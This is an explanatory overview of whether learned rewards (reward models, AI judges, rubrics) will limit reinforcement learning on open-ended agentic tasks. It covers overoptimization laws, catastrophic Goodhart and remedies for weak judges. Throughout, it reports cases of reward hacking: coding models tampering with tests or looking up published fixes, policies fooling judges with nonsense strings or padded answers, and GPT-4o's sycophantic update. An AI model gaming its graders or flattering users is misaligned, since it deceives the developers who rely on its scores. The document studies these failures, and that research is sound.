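# Will learned rewards become the bottleneck as reinforcement learning moves to open-ended agentic tasks?

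## Learned rewards and the tasks that need them

A learned reward is a training score that comes from an AI model's judgement of a piece of work. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, use learned rewards in reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model produces outputs, receives a score for each, and becomes more likely to produce the kind that scored well. A program can score some outputs without this judgement, by comparing the answer to a sum with the known answer or running software against its tests. Language models have advanced quickly on such tasks. Research, writing and long professional assignments can't be checked this way, so reinforcement learning on them depends on a learned reward. That reward can be wrong, and training can then reinforce outputs that scored well because of the error. Researchers disagree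 about whether these errors will eventually limit progress.

### How a score changes a model

Researchers call the model under training the policy. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook also known as the RLHF Book, describes a simple loop: the policy generates answers to a prompt, a scorer rates them, and an optimizer adjusts the policy's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. The adjustment has this form:

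$$\Delta\theta \propto \Psi \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

Here θ is the model's weights, and π(a | s) is the probability that the policy produces output *a* from input *s*. The gradient term gives the direction to move the weights to make *a* more likely. Ψ is a single number for how good *a* was, and it is the only information about the answer's quality that the update uses. The optimizer moves the weights in the gradient's direction if Ψ is positive and in the opposite direction if it is negative.

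Most of the experiments on learned rewards calculate Ψ with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compares several answers to the same prompt. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a study from the data company Scale AI, sampled 16 answers to each medical or scientific question. GRPO subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Training then makes the model more likely to produce answers that scored above the average and less likely to produce those below it. If all the answers get the same score, the differences are zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt. *RePO* (2025), a paper on a variant of GRPO, tries to reduce this problem. Scoring errors do harm when they favour one answer over another, but not when they raise every answer's score equally, because subtracting the average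 removes the increase.

### Where the score comes from

The most dependable scorer is a mechanical verifier, a program that checks an outcome, such as a test suite, a proof checker, or a comparison with a known result. Training on its scores is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). In *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL*, an overview of the field, Wolfe explains that fixed rules are harder to exploit than a model's scores, so developers can train against them for longer, but that they only work for tasks with cleanly checkable outcomes. The Qwen Team (2026), which develops Alibaba's Qwen models, reports in *The Verification Horizon* that some coding models still cheated by looking up the published fix or tampering with the tests.

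A reward model replaces the program with a prediction of human preferences. People compare pairs of answers, and developers train a language model to predict which answer won. The model gives each answer a single score, *r*, and in the usual formulation the probability that people prefer answer A to answer B depends only on the difference *r*(A) − *r*(B). This works for anything people can compare, including poems. But one number has to represent every quality of an answer, and Gunjal and colleagues note that reward models tend to rely on surface features such as length and formatting.

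A judge is a language model that assesses an answer in writing before scoring it. In one of Gunjal and colleagues' baselines, GPT-4o-mini, a cheap OpenAI model from 2024, rated each answer from 1 to 10. Using a judge doesn't require collecting human comparisons, and a new task needs little more than a new prompt. But judges have known biases. Wolfe notes that they favour longer answers, answers in certain positions in the prompt, and their own writing. They also grade poorly on questions they could not answer themselves, which is a problem if the policy is supposed to become better than its judge.

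The fourth option gives the judge a rubric, a list of weighted criteria that usually applies to only one prompt. Gunjal and colleagues had a language model use a reference answer to write 7 to 20 criteria for each question. They gave essential criteria a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7 and optional ones 0.3. The judge then checks specific points, such as whether the answer states that the drug is unsafe in pregnancy, instead of rating the answer's overall quality. These narrower judgments are easier to get right and easier for a person to audit. Early results in medicine and science have made judges with rubrics the standard choice for open-ended training.

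Human experts would have to grade about 320,000 answers in one pass through the roughly 20,000 medical prompts in that study, at 16 answers per prompt. The Qwen Team describes a general conflict between making a reward practical to run at scale, faithful to what people want, and robust when a policy optimizes against it. Tests scale well and are fairly robust, but they cover only a small part of what people want. Judges scale well and are more faithful, but a policy can exploit them as it gets stronger. Expert review is faithful and robust but far too slow.

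### Why open-ended work has no mechanical verifier

An open-ended task has many acceptable results and no program that can rank them. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, said that there is no objective reward for summarizing an article or telling a joke (quoted in Willison, 2024). *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) notes that a good answer in medicine or science has to be correct, complete, relevant and safe at once, and that these requirements can conflict. The person who sets the task may not know all the requirements. The Qwen Team observes that people often discover what they wanted only when they see a result that lacks it.

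Agentic tasks, which a model carries out over many steps with tools such as a browser or a spreadsheet, make grading harder. *Reward Engine* (Feng, Qi et al., 2026), a Huawei study of office work, gives the example of a weekly report that states a completion rate of 92% when the rows of the source file give 78%. A program that checks whether the report exists will pass it. A judge that reads the report as a whole may pass it too, since the page looks fine. The quality of such work depends on the finished file, the steps that led to it and the state the model left the folders and databases in.

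Anyone who thinks to check the completion rate can write a program to recompute it, and Feng and colleagues' system writes checks of this kind. Most assignments therefore have both checkable and open-ended parts, and the checkable share grows as people find new things to check. *AgentOmnia* (2026) describes a training system for agents that sends each attempt to fixed rules, to a judge with a rubric, or to both. *Extending RLVR to Open-Ended Tasks via Verifiable Multiple-Choice Reformulation* (2025) goes further and recasts open-ended prompts as multiple-choice questions, so that a program can mark the choice. The judge must still decide whether the report picked out what the manager needed, or whether a research question was worth asking.

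### Proxy, gold and the gap between them

For a rubric whose weights are all positive, the reward is the sum of the weights of the criteria that the judge marks as met, divided by the sum of all the weights:

$$R = \frac{\sum_i w_i s_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

Here *w* is a criterion's weight, and *s* is 1 if the judge marks the criterion as met and 0 otherwise. A mechanical verifier is the special case with one criterion, which a program checks.

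Suppose a prompt asks for a summary of a drug trial. The rubric gives weight 5 to stating the main result correctly, weight 3 to explaining why the result may not hold for patients over 80, and weight 2 to giving the dose. One answer states the result correctly, mentions that some participants were elderly, and leaves out the dose. It meets only the first criterion, so it should score 5/10, or 0.5. But the judge also gives credit for the second criterion, because the answer mentions elderly participants, and awards 8/10, or 0.8.

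The 0.8 is the proxy reward, the score that training maximizes. The 0.5 is the gold score, given by the gold standard, which is the best available measure of the quality that people actually want. The difference, 0.3, is the proxy–gold gap. The judge's mistake is common. Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 cases in which a training judge credited a criterion that three stronger judges all rejected. In 21% of them, the judge had checked only for the broad topic and ignored the precise claim. In 33%, the criterion had two parts and the answer met only one.

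Training then reinforces the mistake. Suppose a second answer to the same prompt gives the correct result and the dose but doesn't mention age. Its gold score is 0.7, and the judge also gives it 0.7. The average proxy reward for the two answers is 0.75, so GRPO makes the answer with 0.8 more likely and the answer with 0.7 less likely, even though their gold scores, 0.5 and 0.7, rank them the other way round. After division by the standard deviation, the two adjustments are +1 and −1, just as they would be if the judge had scored the answers far apart. *AgentOmnia* lists such sign flips among the errors that a judge's average accuracy can hide. Over many rounds, the policy produces more answers that mention a topic without dealing with it.

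Even a flawless judge would not close the gap entirely, because the rubric can be wrong. An answer that got the trial's result wrong but met the other two criteria would also earn 0.5. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) identifies this as a general weakness of weighted sums, since meeting easy criteria can make up for failing a critical one. Many rubrics also penalize specific faults with negative weights, but this helps only against faults that someone foresaw.

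Experiments differ in what they use as the gold standard. Blinded grading by human specialists is the most convincing option and the rarest, and most experiments use a stronger judge instead. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained policies of up to 8 billion parameters against GPT-4o-mini. Every 20 steps, they had Claude Sonnet 4.6 grade the same answers to medical questions from outside the training set. They kept the stronger judge out of the training loop because it cost 20 times as much. Since that judge has biases of its own, they don't interpret the size of the gap between the two judges' scores. They look instead at the direction in which each judge's scores move over training, because a constant bias in either judge cannot make one curve fall while the other rises.

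In the run with the largest policy, the gold score and the proxy reward both rose until about step 240, when the gold score peaked at 31.2%. The gold score then declined while the proxy reward kept climbing to 72%. Training past the point where the gold score stops rising, while the proxy reward still climbs, is called overoptimization. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) had already measured the same pattern for reward models. Overoptimization differs from overfitting, in which a model memorizes its training examples and does worse on new ones. An overoptimized policy, as Lambert explains, has become better at earning the reward, on new prompts as well as old, but the reward measures the wrong thing.

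OpenAI ran into this problem with a released product, GPT-4o. Lambert recounts in *Lecture 9* that the company updated the model in April 2025 with a reward that drew on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The updated model endorsed nearly anything users told it, including one user's claim to be a god. It had scored well on benchmarks, and users had preferred it in trial comparisons, but expert testers had said it felt off. OpenAI withdrew the update three days after release.

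### When a learned reward is the bottleneck

That policies exploit learned rewards to some degree is hardly in dispute. The claim that learned rewards are the bottleneck is stronger. A learned reward is the bottleneck when gold quality has stopped rising under further training, and when improving the reward would help more than adding compute, training tasks or a better base model, the model from which reinforcement learning starts. (*AgentOmnia* also calls reward scoring a bottleneck, but means the time that judges take to run, which is a matter of hardware.)

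Two of Mahmoud and colleagues' runs show that a policy can exploit its reward without that reward being a bottleneck. They trained the same 7-billion-parameter policy on the same medical prompts with the same settings, and changed only the judge. With GPT-4o-mini as judge, the policy's score on HealthBench, a medical benchmark with physician-written rubrics, peaked at 0.293 at step 200 and then declined. With a stronger judge, GPT-OSS-120B, the score was still rising at the last checkpoint, where it reached 0.316. The policy exploited the stronger judge too, since at each checkpoint the three reference judges unanimously rejected between 15% and 21% of the criteria that judge had newly credited. It kept improving anyway, whereas under the weaker judge it needed a better reward rather than more training to improve further.

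Even that comparison covers only half the test, because it does not compare a better judge with a better base model. Yang and colleagues' medical runs come close to doing so. They repair a flawed reward by leaving out a random part of the rubric at each training step, so that no single trick earns reward every time. With a 4-billion-weight policy, this raised the average gold score late in training from 23.2% to 26.2% at best. Starting from an 8-billion-weight model and leaving the reward unchanged gave 28.2%. Both runs without the repair were past their peak, so gold quality had stopped rising, but the better base model raised the score more than this particular repair did. A stronger judge might have raised it further than the better base model.

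Forecasts for longer and more open-ended tasks fall into three groups. The first is that exploitation of learned rewards will limit training more as runs lengthen and policies grow more capable, on the principle that, in Lambert's words, "optimizing a proxy hard enough always breaks it". The second is that judges and rubrics will remain adequate if developers keep rebuilding them as the policy improves, as the Qwen Team urges. The third is that the main limit will be compute, the supply of realistic tasks or the base model, which according to the RLHF Book determines the vast majority of what a finished model can do.

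## The case that longer training will widen the gap

People who expect learned rewards to limit training usually start from a 2022 experiment by Gao and two colleagues at OpenAI. Human graders would have been too expensive, so the researchers used a model in their place and called its ratings the gold score. They asked how long a policy can train against a separate reward model before its gold score starts to fall, and whether a larger reward model, or one trained on more data, delays the decline.

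### A law for the turning point

"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" used the scores of a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the gold standard. In each of 100,000 pairs of answers, the answer with the higher score was labelled as preferred. The researchers then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels and used each as the proxy reward for a policy with 1.2 billion parameters.

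Larger reward models gave higher gold scores and delayed overoptimization. Training on more comparisons also helped, but reward models of every size barely beat chance with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons.

To compare these runs, Gao and colleagues measured how far each policy had moved from its starting point. They used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}\right]$$

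Here π₀ is the policy before reinforcement learning, π is the current policy, and the average runs over answers *y* that the current policy writes. KL is zero if the two policies are identical. It grows as the trained policy comes to favour answers that the original would rarely have given. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat. KL behaves like a squared distance, so they worked with its square root, *d*, and found that this formula fitted the gold reward under reinforcement learning:

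$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

*R* is the gain in gold reward over the starting policy, in standard deviations of the gold scores. The coefficient α sets how fast the gold reward rises, and β sets how strongly the reward model's errors lower it. Gao and colleagues attribute β mostly to the policy leaving the range of answers the reward model was trained on. For instance, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may keep rewarding length after extra length has stopped helping. In their runs, α was nearly the same for every size of reward model, while β fell smoothly as the reward model grew.

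The peak is where the slope of *R* is zero:

$$\alpha - \beta \log d - \beta = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad d^* = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}, \qquad R(d^*) = \beta d^*$$

If, for illustration, α = 1 and β = 0.4, the peak distance is e^1.5, or 4.48, which is a KL of about 20 nats, and the gold reward there is 1.79. With a somewhat worse reward model, where β = 0.5, the peak distance drops to 2.72, a KL of about 7.4 nats, and the gold reward at the peak is 1.36. A developer who kept training against the worse model until 20 nats would get 1.12, and by 55 nats the whole gain would be gone. The peak distance depends exponentially on α/β, so a modest loss of reward quality makes the peak come much earlier.

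The formula can't describe the very start of training, because its slope is infinite at *d* = 0. But it has also fit runs other than those it was derived from. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) applied it to methods that train a policy on preference comparisons without a separate reward model. With GPT-4's preferences as the gold standard, the formula's typical error was half that of a quadratic curve.

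Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the amount of data enters. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive one. They treat training as a choice among many possible answers whose gold rewards follow a normal distribution, where the only information about those rewards comes from *M* comparisons. The gain in gold reward then can't exceed

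$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

where σ is the standard deviation of the gold reward, *K* is the policy's KL budget, and *p* is the share of all possible answers that suit a given prompt. Comparisons only help to choose among the answers that appear in them, and the best of *N* draws from a normal distribution improves very slowly as *N* grows. Once *K* passes the logarithm, more training can't raise this ceiling. Ten times as many comparisons lift the logarithm by only about 2.3 nats.

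They tested the square-root-of-logarithm form with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons, and it explained 97% to 99% of the variation. This is the most discouraging result for anyone who hopes to solve the problem by collecting more preferences. However, they moved the policy by selecting or reweighting sampled answers rather than by reinforcement learning. The bound also doesn't apply directly to judges that work from a prompt, because *M* counts the comparisons used to train a reward model, while such a judge draws on everything it learned in its own training.

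Both laws also assume that the reward stays fixed. Gao and colleagues calculated the effect of replacing the reward model during training. With *k* reward models in succession, each covering an equal part of the distance, the gold reward rises by β*d* log *k*. In the example with β = 0.4, using two reward models instead of one would raise the gold reward at 20 nats from 1.79 to about 3.0. The calculation assumes that α and β stay the same from round to round, so each new reward model must work as well on the improved policy as the last one did on the earlier policy. Much of the dispute is about whether that is possible.

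### From short answers to long trajectories

An agent may write tens of thousands of tokens, the word fragments in which language models produce text, before anyone scores its work. KL adds up over them. In a proof, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, use the fact that the KL divergence of a whole trajectory is the sum of the divergences at each action along it:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\text{trajectory}) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s_t)\,\|\,\pi_0(\cdot \mid s_t)\big)\right]$$

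Here *s* is the model's entire input at step *t*. Each token a language model writes is an action.

Suppose training shifts a policy by 0.01 nats per token, a change too small to notice in any one sentence. Over a 300-token answer, this adds up to 3 nats, which is short of the peak in both examples above. Over a 100,000-token trajectory, it adds up to 1,000 nats. Under the formula with β = 0.4, the gold reward falls back to zero at 148 nats. To stop at the 20-nat peak over that trajectory, the policy could shift by only 0.0002 nats per token.

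This is a long extrapolation. Gao and colleagues fitted their law to single replies to short prompts. Their closest case to an agent was WebGPT, which answers questions with the help of a browser, and they mention that the curves looked similar there. They also warn against using KL to compare different kinds of optimization. Picking the best of many samples uses far less KL than reinforcement learning does for the same improvement, and a policy can drift in ways that affect neither the proxy reward nor the gold reward, such as when an agent starts wording its notes to itself differently.

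Length also need not matter if the number of separate scores grows with it. Suppose a task consists of 300 unrelated short questions, each scored separately. If each answer can drift by 20 nats before its gold reward peaks, the whole trajectory can drift by 6,000. Length becomes dangerous when a single judgment covers the whole trajectory, as when a judge sees only the finished report, because the policy then has thousands of steps in which to find something that sways that judgment.

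Aouad and colleagues write that with long-running agents, "one only expects such a problem to be exacerbated". But they offer this as motivation for their study, and their experiments used only the opening prompts of chatbot conversations. Extending the argument from short answers to agents therefore depends on the arithmetic of KL and on the suspicion, examined in a later section, that long trajectories are harder to judge.

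### Rare but enormous errors

Developers usually guard against drift by subtracting a penalty from the reward in proportion to the policy's KL divergence, so that the policy moves only where the extra reward exceeds the penalty. Gao and colleagues found that the penalty worked like early stopping in their runs. At any given KL, the gold score was no better with the penalty than without it, although they caution that other settings might give a different result. Kwa and colleagues proved that for one kind of error the penalty can fail completely.

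In one model, the proxy reward is the sum of true quality and an error. If the error has light tails, as a normal distribution does, the probability of a large error shrinks at least exponentially with its size. If it has heavy tails, the probability shrinks more slowly than any exponential, so very large errors are rare but still common enough to be a problem.

Suppose that one in a million of the starting policy's answers gets a score at least 100 points too high. A policy that learns to give such answers one time in a hundred raises its average reward by about 1 point, and its KL rises by only 0.08 nats. If one answer in a billion gets a score at least 1,000 points too high, giving those one time in a thousand also raises the average reward by about 1 point, but the KL rises by only 0.013 nats. The larger the errors the policy exploits, the less KL it needs for the same gain in reward.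 With tails this heavy, it can reach any average reward with a KL as close to zero as one likes, while nearly all its answers stay the same and their true quality doesn't improve. If the tails were light, with the probability of an error larger than *x* equal to e^−*x*, both changes would require nearly 1 nat.

Kwa and colleagues call the heavy-tailed outcome catastrophic Goodhart, after the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim for it. It may not matter much for current systems. They examined two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters, and found their rewards consistent with light tails. They also searched for token sequences with extreme scores, but the best one they found was so improbable that producing it 1% of the time would have required 13 nats of KL divergence and raised the average reward by 0.03. The effect can't occur when the reward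 has an upper limit, as the rubric scores described earlier do, since they can't exceed 1. The theorem also shows only that policies with this outcome exist, not that training would find them.

Light-tailed errors don't guarantee safety either. Kwa and colleagues proved that if the errors have light tails and are unrelated to true quality, true quality can rise without limit as developers relax the penalty. But Gao and colleagues' gold scores still fell. Kwa and colleagues' explanation is that errors and quality are related in practice, because whatever inflates the score also tends to make the answer worse.

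A policy can also reach the limit of a capped reward with nonsense. In October 2025 Andrej Karpathy described such a case to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. A judge was scoring a model's solutions to mathematics problems, and the reward suddenly jumped to nearly perfect. The solutions began sensibly and then turned into "dhdhdhdh". Nothing like this string had appeared in the judge's training data, and the judge scored solutions containing it as certainly correct. Developers can add the string to the training data with a score of zero, but Karpathy said that the new judge would have other weaknesses because "there's an infinity of adversarial examples."

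Karpathy thought that training against a judge might work for 10 or 20 steps, but that "you can't do 100 or 1,000". That estimate was too pessimistic, since gold scores in the medical experiments described in the previous section rose for 200 steps or more against judges that never changed. Karpathy also conceded that adversarial examples would probably become harder to find after a few rounds of repairing the judge, though he wasn't sure. So the argument depends on whether each round of repair allows more training than the one before, and neither the interview nor the theorem settles that.

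### No stronger judge at the frontier

The easiest way to repair a judge is to replace it with a stronger one. Mahmoud and colleagues' weaker judge agreed with their reference judges on 76% to 82% of criteria. Their stronger judge, which agreed on 92%, reduced exploitation but did not end it. A company training the most capable model in existence has no stronger judge to use. It can use its previous model or a copy of the model it is training, but if the training works, the policy will become more capable than either.

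*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer et al., 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, recreated this situation with competition-style mathematics problems. The researchers trained a policy of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class against a smaller judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which they never updated. They used an answer key to track accuracy but not to reward this policy. The judge could solve about 67% of the held-out problems. The policy started slightly below that and soon passed it. From then on, its reward kept rising while the judge's verdicts matched the answer key less and less. The policy's accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then declined, whereas a policy trained on the answer key reached 77.3%. When the researchers weakened the judge further, the policy began exploiting it sooner.

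Kenton and colleagues conclude that the problem "worsens precisely when the judge is weaker than the policy". They also point out a practical consequence. In a task with no answer key, developers can't see where accuracy peaks, so they don't know when to stop. A judge that fails late in training is much less of a problem if someone can tell that it has failed. At the frontier the missing stronger judge is also the missing gold standard, and only human experts are left to take its place. (The purpose of the study was to test a remedy, in which a second copy of the policy criticizes each solution before the judge rules. The results for that belong with the other repairs.)

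Two groups have offered general explanations of why greater capability should make exploitation worse. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a survey from Fudan University, proposes the Proxy Compression Hypothesis. It holds that any grader reduces an answer's many qualities to a score, so very different answers, such as a valid proof and a fabricated argument that looks like one, can score the same. If the fabrication is easier to produce, training will drift towards it, and a more capable policy is better at finding such shortcuts. In agentic tasks, the policy may also learn to alter the tests or logs that its score depends on. The survey uses the hypothesis to organize many known cases but doesn't test it against a rival explanation.

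*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) models a designer who cares about outcomes and conveys some of those preferences to an agent through a proxy reward. The agent knows its environment and chooses the policy that maximizes the proxy. A robot with random controls falls over and lies on the floor, which is useless but harmless, whereas a superintelligent robot that maximizes a random reward rearranges the world to suit it. The paper proves that, under its assumptions, a capable agent's results stay closer to the second robot's unless the reward carries an impractically large amount of information about the designer's preferences. Limiting the agent's capability by the right amount produces valuable outcomes instead. Performance therefore rises and then falls with capability, much as the gold score in Gao and colleagues' runs rises and then falls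 with KL.

The proof is about catastrophe, a much stronger claim than a bottleneck, and it needs assumptions that current training doesn't meet. It assumes that the agent maximizes its reward exactly, while real policies are nowhere near the maximum. It also assumes that the reward is fixed, though Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that developers can typically modify an objective when they see it going wrong. The point about information does apply to present systems. If a more capable policy needs a more informative reward, the developer needs a source for that information, and a judge with the same blind spots as the policy adds little.

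In *Over Optimization*, a chapter of the RLHF Book, Lambert calls the problem "fundamental and unavoidable" when the reward is a learned model. Even if that is true, the problem might never become the main limit, because developers could run out of compute or good tasks before they reach the peak. Lambert also lists larger policies among the remedies, saying they can earn more reward while staying closer to their starting point, whereas the Fudan survey suggests the opposite.

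### What would count against the view

On this view, the gold score should peak in every sufficiently long run against a fixed learned reward, and a better reward would only delay the peak. Longer runs should also uncover weaknesses that shorter ones miss. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of research on unreliable graders, describes an experiment in which researchers planted biases in judges and waited for policies to exploit them. Policies exploited six of the eight biases, after 68 to 478 steps, and generally took longer over biases that were less related to the task. They never exploited the other two. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen behavior that the policy has already produced, so weaknesses that the policy never finds do no harm, even though a judge may well have infinitely many, as Karpathy said.

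The view also implies that the gap should widen as policies become more capable than their judges, but the evidence for this is weaker than some of its proponents suggest. Gao and colleagues compared policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters against the same reward model. Both policies' gold scores peaked at almost the same KL, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend, and the researchers advise caution in extrapolating because neither policy was capable enough to manipulate its reward model deliberately. Kenton and colleagues did see faster exploitation with a weaker judge, but weakening the judge changes both its quality and how far it lags behind the policy.

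In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Haosen Wang (2026) tried to separate the two by training small policies on school mathematics with 12 different pairings of policy and judge. One pairing had a policy of 0.5 billion parameters and a judge of 3 billion, and another had 1.5 billion and 7 billion. The judge's lead was larger in the first pairing. If the lead were what mattered, that judge should have held out at least as long, but the policy began to fool it 2.6 times sooner. This happened after 5 to 7 nats of KL, compared with 14 to 16 nats in the two runs of the other pairing for which Wang measured KL this way. Across all 12 pairings, policies fooled a judge less deeply if it started out better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

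With only 12 pairings, Wang could not formally rule out an effect of the lead. Only one judge was smaller than its policy, and it solved about as many problems as the policy did, so the experiment provides little evidence about judges that have clearly fallen behind. Still, if Wang is right, the lack of a stronger judge matters less than it seems, because a company would need a judge that can tell good work from bad on the task, whether or not it is more capable than the policy overall. That would be somewhat reassuring for mathematics, but less so for research, where it isn't clear that any current judge can do this reliably.

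The kind of mistake a grader makes also seems to matter. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) trained a model to explain decisions by naming the features behind them, a task for which a program could compute the true score. Training for 150 steps against an AI judge raised the true score from 0.731 to 0.865, about as much as training on the true score itself, and left a gap of only 0.036. So an imperfect learned reward can do nearly as well as a perfect one, at least in a short run on a narrow task. But when a more generous grader accepted any set of features sufficient for the decision, the policy learned to list eight where only three mattered. The true score fell to 0.667, and the gap grew to 0.273.

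Much stronger evidence against the view would be a run of several thousand steps on long agentic tasks, trained against a fixed judge no more capable than the policy, in which blinded experts kept preferring the later versions. A rising score from a second AI judge would not be enough, because in one set of experiments that *Checking the Checkers* covers, policies trained against judges able to reason at length produced outputs that also fooled the gold judge. The forecast could also fail even if the law behind it holds and every fixed reward has a peak. This would happen if developers replaced their judges often enough that training moved to a new reward before reaching the old one's peak, and if each new judge worked as well on the stronger policy as the last judge did on the weaker one.

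## The case that AI judges and rubrics will keep pace

Policies and judges are both language models, so a developer who has built a stronger policy can use it as the basis for a stronger judge. This is the main reason to expect each new judge to work as well on the improved policy as the last judge did on the previous policy. At the frontier, the judge can't be more capable than the policy overall. People who think judges will keep up reply that the judge only has to be good at evaluating this policy's work on this task. They argue that judging may be easier than producing the work, that the developer can give the judge information the policy doesn't have, and that the judge can itself be trained to evaluate through reinforcement learning.

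### Recognizing a better answer

Writing a good story means searching through a vast number of possible stories, whereas judging two drafts only means reading them. Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Curriculum RL*, call this asymmetry the generation–verification gap and define it so that they can measure it:

$$\text{gap} = \mathbb{E}\big[Q(y_{\text{chosen}})\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[Q(y)\big]$$

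Here *Q* is an answer's true quality, *y* is a single answer from the model, and *y*-chosen is the answer the model picks from *N* of its own. Suppose a model writes two drafts, with qualities of 0.4 and 0.6. The average quality of a single draft is 0.5. If the model picks the better draft 70% of the time, the average quality of its choice is 0.54, so the gap is 0.04. Training can then make the model more likely to write the kind of draft it picks.

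Any selection better than chance produces a gap, so the definition is easy to satisfy. Motwani and colleagues had two Qwen3 models, with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters, write several story drafts for each prompt and choose one by comparing every pair. With GPT-5.2 as the gold standard, the chosen drafts beat single drafts even when the model had only two to choose from. The advantage grew with the number of drafts and was always larger for the 8-billion-parameter model.

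It is harder to show that a policy can train on these choices without learning to exploit them. A copy of the policy is the judge most likely to share its blind spots. In Motwani and colleagues' runs with a fixed rubric, the training reward rose almost to its maximum, but the stories did not consistently improve when judged by GPT-5.2.

Their remedy kept the judge, a frozen copy of the starting model, but changed the criteria it applied. The judge compared eight stories in pairs on one criterion, such as plot coherence, and each story's reward was the share of the other seven that it beat. Every 100 steps, the researchers added a criterion from a prepared list and gave it half the weight. They chose that interval because policies trained on a single criterion kept improving on it while the overall quality of their stories peaked around step 100.

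With this schedule, the 4-billion-parameter policy was still improving after 1,000 steps, as judged by GPT-5.2. Three professional annotators each compared 500 pairs of stories, shown in random order, and preferred the trained model's story to the original model's 70.5% of the time. So a model can learn to write stories that people prefer without a judge stronger than itself. But the annotators read no stories from partway through training, so the evidence that the model was still improving late in the run comes only from an AI judge.

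The same recipe worked better for larger models. When each model trained against its own frozen copy, the win rate over the starting model rose from 54.6% at 0.6 billion parameters to 75.2% at 14 billion. We would expect the opposite if more capable policies simply found more ways to fool their judges. But a Llama model with only 3 billion parameters reached 76.4%, so size is not all that matters. Also, 14 billion parameters is far from the frontier.

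Comparing answers in pairs accounted for much of the gain in fiction. When Kenton and colleagues tried it on math problems, the policy exploited the judge sooner than when the judge scored solutions one at a time, because the judge preferred solutions for reasons other than correctness. A judging method that works well in one field may therefore not work in another.

### Giving the judge information the policy lacks

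Shared blind spots matter less when the judge doesn't have to rely on its own knowledge. One question in Gunjal and colleagues' medical training set asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give a 65-kilogram man with severe acidosis over the first four hours. The standard formula gives 780 milliequivalents, but the reference answer recommends starting with about 150, because correcting the acidosis too fast is dangerous. The rubric drawn from that answer includes the 150 figure, so the judge only has to look for it, while the policy has to work out the dose from the question alone.

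To find out how much this helps, Gunjal and colleagues trained the same model, Qwen2.5-7B, with several different rewards. GPT-4o-mini judged every run, and only the material it received changed. They scored the resulting policies on 1,000 HealthBench conversations. Before this training, the model scored 0.0818.

| What the judge had besides the question and the answer | Score after training |
|---|---|
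| Nothing (plain rating from 1 to 10) | 0.2489 |
| A generic rubric, the same for every question | 0.2472 |
| A rubric for that question, with criteria marked one by one and summed | 0.2979 |
| A reference answer | 0.3155 |
| A rubric for that question, with one overall rating from 1 to 10 | 0.3194 |

The rise from 0.2489 to 0.3194 is a relative gain of 28%, and the version that Gunjal and colleagues published at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026 reports gains of up to 31%. The middle rows of the table suggest that the gain came mostly from the information the judge received, and that the rubric was mainly a way of supplying it. A checklist with no information about the particular question didn't help, while a reference answer with no checklist did almost as well as the best rubric. In a separate test, rubrics that OpenAI's o3-mini wrote with access to a reference answer led to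 a score of 35.9%, compared with 32.4% for rubrics it wrote without one.

GPT-4o-mini also graded the final HealthBench answers, so some of the gain may reflect that model's grading biases. GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, is less vulnerable to this problem because it has an answer key. The policy trained with plain ratings scored 34.1% on this test and the best rubric-trained policy scored 38.6%, but the latter's score varied by about 4 points between evaluations, so the advantage is suggestive at best.

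The method needs reference answers that are better than the policy's own. Human experts can write them, and for research tasks developers can draw criteria from published papers. A model can also produce better material than its usual answers if it has more time and a search engine. *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has a model investigate each question before it writes the rubric. The model being trained can do this itself, and the rubrics from its third round gave the best overall results. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), which trains agents to write research reports, attaches supporting evidence to each factual criterion so that the judge can check claims against a source instead of relying on memory. In both cases the judge's advantage comes from extra work rather than a more capable model.

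A judge can have all the facts and still misread a criterion. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (Mehta, Panavas and colleagues, 2026) describes how experts at Surge AI, a company that sells expert-written training data, test each criterion before using it. The expert grades a sample answer and checks that the judge gives the same verdict, then edits the answer to reverse the correct verdict and checks that the judge's verdict changes too. One criterion required a poem to avoid alliteration, and the judge flagged the words "his heart", so the expert rewrote the criterion to define poetic alliteration more precisely.

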